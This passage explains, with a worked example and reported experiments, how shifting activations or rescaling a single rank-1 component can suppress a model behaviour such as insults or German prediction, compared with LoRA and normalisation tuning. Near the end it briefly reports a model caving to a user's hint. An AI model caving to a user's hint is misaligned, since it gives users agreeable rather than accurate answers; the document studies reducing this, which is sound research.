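Shifting an activation can suppress a behaviour while leaving the weights that produce it in place. Suppose a hidden unit in the MLP pushes the model towards insults when its input is above zero. On a provocative prompt the input is 1.5. A bias of −2 lowers it to −0.5, so the unit outputs zero after a ReLU. The weights that turn the unit's activity into insults are unchanged. A prompt that drives the original input to 3 will still activate the unit, and so will later training that raises the bias enough.

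The bias has suppressed the insults without erasing anything. LoRA and full tuning can also bypass a component, so this alone is no reason to prefer them. They could also change the weights that produce the insults, but a loss that scores only the output doesn't require them to.

### Rescaling what is already there

Rescaling can be extremely precise if one knows what to rescale. In a small experiment from August 2026, researchers destroyed a 67-million-parameter language model's ability to predict German by training a single number. They had previously split the model's weight matrices into sums of rank-1 components, each reading the input along one direction $v$ and writing along another, $u$. One component in an attention value matrix had an automatically generated label that mentioned only German. The researchers trained only this component's strength $m$, which started at 1.

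The loss pushed German predictions towards chance level and penalised changes on English text. Training the single number on about four German tokens achieved this while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA on all the matrices needed 32 tokens, although it trained about 55,000 parameters at rank 1 and about 221,000 at rank 4. The researchers searched for a good learning rate for each method and amount of data.

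The penalty protected only English, and LoRA often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well. Tuning the single number left French and Spanish almost untouched but damaged Italian, and the component also responded to Italian text. Rescaling 16 components chosen by a ranking harmed the other languages too, since most of those components responded to foreign text in general. So the precision depended on picking the right component, and tuning few parameters did not guarantee it. The method also needed far more data than the four tokens, because finding and labelling the components had already used a great deal of German text.

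Normalisation-layer tuning also rescales, but what it can rescale is quite different. Changing the component's strength changes the layer's output by

$$\Delta y = (m-1)\,u\,(v^{\top}z),$$

which depends on a combination of coordinates, $v^{\top}z$, that happens to track German. A gain scales only a single coordinate, which need not track anything in particular, and does so for every matrix that reads from the normalisation layer. The component affected only the values in one attention layer and left the queries and keys alone. Changing the strength of a component is really a rank-1 update with its directions fixed in advance, so the result says more about well-aimed LoRA than about tuning gains.

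Less precisely targeted rescaling has done worse. In the image generators, Meral and colleagues fitted scales on the gates that control each block's contribution, but these had less than 30% of the constant vectors' effect. Gupta and colleagues multiplied Gemma 2 2B's attention to a user's hint by 0.1 in every layer. This removed 75% of the caving that the hint had caused, but also 76% of the accuracy that the hint had added when it was correct.
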